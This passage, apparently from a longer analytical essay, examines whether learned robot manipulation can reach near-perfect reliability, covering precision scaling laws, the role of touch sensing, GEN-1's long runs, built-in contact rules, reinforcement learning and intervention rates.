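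Average success can therefore rise while long jobs keep failing. Suppose a robot misses its grasp on 10% of steps and has a more unusual failure on another 1%, such as a toy brick jamming in the gripper. Training that eliminates the missed grasps raises success per step from 89% to 99%, which looks almost perfect on a benchmark of short tasks. But the robot still fails to finish nearly two out of three jobs of 100 steps, and the unusual failures are harder to train away because few recordings show them. If the robot notices and repairs nine in ten of these failures, it finishes 90% of the jobs.

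This arithmetic underestimates reliability when failures cluster. For example, a robot that only fails by dropping one particular glass will finish every job in a house without that glass.

### What the forecasts imply about the last few per cent

These predictions are again inferences. If the robot-data forecast is right, the remaining failures will keep getting rarer as companies record more action, including recoveries from mistakes, and recordings that include touch will help with tasks that depend on it. The multimodal-scaling forecast implies that a better general model will detect when something has gone wrong and try another approach, and that it can interpret touch-sensor readings much as it interprets a picture.

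If the simulation forecast is right, robots can rehearse rare failures millions of times in simulation, and what they learn from simulated touch will transfer to real robot fingers. The new-architecture forecast implies that policies trained by imitation will stop improving before they are reliable, and that models that predict how a contact will feel should do better than models that only receive the touch signal.

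### The price of precision

*The Curse of Precision* measures how much data precise manipulation requires. In its main task, a simulated arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the clearance from 10 millimetres down to 4. At each clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent $\alpha$ shrank from 0.72 at 10 millimetres to 0.19 at 4. Halving the failures took 2.6 times as many demonstrations at the loosest setting and about 38 times as many at the tightest.

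The researchers combined these results into one law:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, $P$ is the clearance, and $m$ and $n$ are constants. The limit $c$ is the tightest clearance that the whole system can approach. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the fraction grows without bound, and $N$ grows exponentially with it. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. The fitted constants give the following amounts if the logarithm is to base 2, the base that fits the success rates.

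| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 29 million |

The lower rows are long extrapolations, because the training sets had roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The law matches three different success rates with a single value of $c$, but these are not independent tests, because the researchers calculated all three rates from the same fitted lines.

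Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit, $c$, to 3.85 millimetres. Replacing cautious demonstrations, which paused to realign the peg, with direct ones lowered it to 1.27, even though about half of the direct attempts failed and the researchers had to discard them. Keeping the objects' sizes and angles fixed and varying only their positions lowered it to 1.00.

This result should concern a company that records chores in thousands of homes. Variety makes a robot better in unfamiliar rooms, but here it raised the amount of data needed to reach a given precision, and a household robot needs both. The researchers conclude that "data is not all you need" near the limit. The robot-data camp can reply that these policies had no robot pretraining, and that pretraining might lower $c$ by teaching skills that many tasks share. The study covers only simulation and imitation, so it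 can't be used to test that reply.

### Brooks's argument about touch

A wrist camera still cannot see the point where a finger presses on an object. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that this dooms the main training method for humanoids. In premises:

1. Humanoids make economic sense as general workers only if they come close to human dexterity.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and the muscles sense force as well.
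3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. They could draw on existing technology for recording and sending sound, pictures and writing.
4. Nobody has comparable technology for capturing, storing and replaying touch.
5. Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on video of people's hands, which leaves touch out.

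Brooks concludes that these robots will not become dexterous no matter how much video they learn from. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also doubts that a policy mapping each sensor reading to a movement is the right thing to learn, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He has a stake in this, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

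His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. The difference shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match using sight and the forces she could feel in her muscles. She had also spent a lifetime learning with touch, unlike a robot trained on video.

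### Experiments that remove touch

The best-controlled test on a real robot comes from the Toyota Research Institute. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, kept the demonstrations and network design fixed and varied only whether the robot had touch pads on its fingers and a camera on its wrist. The robot had other cameras in every condition. Each figure in the table comes from 60 trials.

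| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a marker in an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped with all three, and for the bag and the whiteboard it was significantly better than the wrist camera. It made no difference to placing a rigid block, which succeeded 60% of the time either way. Brooks is therefore right about only some tasks. The robot with both senses still failed to insert the plug half the time, so adding touch was not enough to make it reliable.

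Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, came closer to testing Brooks's claim about human data. They recorded people wearing a glove that measured pressure at four places on each fingertip, and trained a robot hand on 1,000 of these recordings and 150 robot demonstrations per task. The five tasks included screwing in a light bulb and turning a single page. The robot scored 26 out of 100 with images and hand motions but no touch, 42 with touch added, and 70 when it also learned to predict upcoming touch signals.

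The scores give partial credit and rest on ten trials per task, but those limits are unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. The gap supports Brooks's complaint about training on video and weakens his premise that nobody can capture touch. Twenty pressure readings are a tiny fraction of what a hand feels, but they were still useful. Yang and colleagues got their gains by treating the touch readings as small greyscale images and feeding them to a network pretrained on ordinary images, so touch may not need its own front end, at least for crude sensing.

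The jump from 42 to 70 favours the new-architecture forecast's emphasis on prediction. *VT-WAM* (2026) reports a similar effect in a world action model, where predicting touch raised success from 55% to 65% at wiping a vase and from 25% to 40% at inserting a tube. Further changes that made the model attend more to touch raised these rates to 85% and 55%.

A robot may need touch more during training than during use. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used a teacher policy with touch input to train a vision-only policy. The vision-only policy succeeded 77.5% of the time on four tasks, compared with 61.5% for a policy trained without such a teacher and 79.5% for the teacher. If this result holds more widely, a company could fit touch sensors to a few training robots and sell cheaper ones without them.

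Using touch also doesn't always require a large collection of touch data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a pretrained policy using 50 demonstrations per task and no earlier touch training, and averaged 77.5% on six tasks. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used no robot training. Astra wrote itself guidance for each task from expert demonstrations, then controlled a simulated arm using camera images and touch readings. It inserted a tube into a hole 99% of the time with touch and 31% without. When the tube stuck, Astra pushed gently in different directions and continued in the one with the least resistance.

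Astra averaged 93.8% over five tasks, close to the 96.2% of the best policy trained specially for touch. This strongly supports the multimodal-scaling forecast, since a general model can evidently interpret a touch signal. However, simulated sensors are probably easier to work with than real ones. Yang and colleagues found that baseline readings shifted whenever they replaced their sensor pads.

### GEN-1's long runs

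Generalist reports the most reliable results so far for a learned policy across several tasks. GEN-1 averaged 99% on three tasks, each with about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1's performance partly refutes Brooks, since its base model learned only from people wearing recording devices. However, the wearers could feel what they were doing, and Generalist itself blames a lack of force feedback for the slow, stiff movements people make when they steer robots remotely. Brooks also accepts that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts without sensing through its fingers. Sliding a phone into a case, which GEN-1 can do, is a better counterexample, though Generalist has published no comparison with and without touch.

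Long unbroken runs are more informative than a success rate rounded to 99%. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which a robot with a 1% failure rate would almost never manage. If that run was typical, GEN-1's true failure rate on the task is probably below 0.2%. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but a robot with a failure rate of about 3% could do the same. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of 200 successes in a row, so a company that filmed several attempts could expect to get one such run.

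Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% and that some jobs need more than that. Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5* lists a successor that learns tasks from demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds, but learning a task quickly does not mean performing it reliably.

### Built-in rules for contact

Some roboticists think collecting so much data is the wrong approach to contact. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, gave a robot four kinds of motion: moving freely, sliding along a surface, pushing or pulling in a line, and turning about an axis. A person guides the arm through a task once. Software splits the recording where the forces change, and the robot repeats the task while pushing sideways to find out what restrains it. It then stores the order of the motions and the contacts that end them, but not the exact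 distances and angles. When it turns a key, for example, it keeps turning until the lock stops it.

In one test, the robot had to move a part past pins hidden inside a puzzle board. It succeeded ten times out of ten on the original board and on two others with different pins. Four methods that learned directly from 30 demonstrations never finished any board. On an unfamiliar door lock, the robot failed all 20 attempts at first. It succeeded in 15 of 20 after a person corrected it once, and in all 20 after a second correction.

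Li and Brock give two reasons why more data might not achieve the same result. Tiny differences at the moment of contact can lead to very different outcomes, so the relationship a network has to learn is almost chaotic. And skilled people rarely jam a key, so their demonstrations seldom show how to free one.

Those who favour more data can fairly reply that thirty demonstrations without robot pretraining are a weak baseline, since GEN-1 had half a million hours of pretraining data. Generalist also describes GEN-1 recovering from mistakes in ways nobody taught it for the task, such as setting down a badly held washer and picking it up again, or wedging it in a slot to change its grip. If pretraining supplies such behaviour, demonstrators don't need to teach it. The built-in rules also have a narrow range. They can't handle soft objects, some objects needed stickers for the camera to track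 them, and the researchers adjusted force limits by hand for latches and drawers.

A fair test would compare the four built-in motions with a pretrained policy on a set of unfamiliar locks. If the built-in motions succeeded, that would count somewhat against all four forecasts, including LeCun's, because people wrote the rules and the robot did not learn to predict anything.

### Learning from its own trials

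Learning from its own attempts took FetchMan past its plateau in simulation, and human corrections did the same for the clothes-folding robot.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, asked whether practice on some tasks improves others. They had π0.5 pick up objects in simulated homes, starting from about 30% success. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate how well things would turn out after each movement. Training pushed its estimate $Q$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ towards

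$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The team used the critic in two ways. In the first, π0.5 stayed fixed and generated 32 possible movements, and the robot made the one with the highest estimated value. In the second, the team trained π0.5 further so that it would produce high-value movements itself.

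Practising a single task made the policy worse with unfamiliar objects. As the number of tasks grew to 144, success rose by as much as 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Copying the successful attempts gave much smaller gains. Retraining also lowered the policy's success rate on wine bottles, which were not among the practice objects, to 12%, while the fixed policy with a critic reached 44%.

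These are large gains from a low start, so they are weak evidence about the last few per cent. Generalist used reinforcement learning in reaching 99%, but it also changed the data, computing power and control method between GEN-0 and GEN-1, and has not reported how much each contributed.

### Counting interventions

Customers care how often a person has to help a robot. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use its models. One of them, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in warehouses, and one robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean nine interventions of two minutes or fifty of twenty seconds, which would place very different demands on staff. At best, one person could look after 27 such robots, but in practice fewer, because two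 robots will sometimes need help at once.

The other company, Weave, folds laundry for customers in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining of π0.6, interventions per load halved and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. The deployed models learned from examples rather than by reinforcement, so the gain is evidence for training on recorded action. It also lends some support to Goldberg's plan to sell robots early and let them collect data on the job. However, intervention counts can overstate a robot's reliability because they omit mistakes nobody noticed, such as a shirt in the wrong customer's pile.

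### Whose forecast a reliable robot would support

All four camps could cite the gains that Korniak and colleagues report as support. π0.5 combines web pretraining with robot data, its practice took place entirely in simulation, and the critic used to improve it predicts the consequences of actions, though only as a single number. The study used no other starting model, so it can't show which of these the practice depended on.

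GEN-1 is less ambiguous evidence, because nearly all of its parameters were trained from scratch and pretraining on human action improved its predecessor from 19% to 64%. This supports the robot-data forecast. But Generalist has not given a vision-language model the same final training, and such a model might also have reached 99%.

A better test would extend the four-recipe race by giving a starting model from each recipe the same practice. A robot that never succeeds learns little from practice, so researchers would first have to bring all four models to the same success rate, say 90%, and then count the further trials each needed to reach 99%. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 attempts per model. That would take months in a home, but Ultra's robots pack well over 100 items an hour, so one robot could do it in about three shifts.
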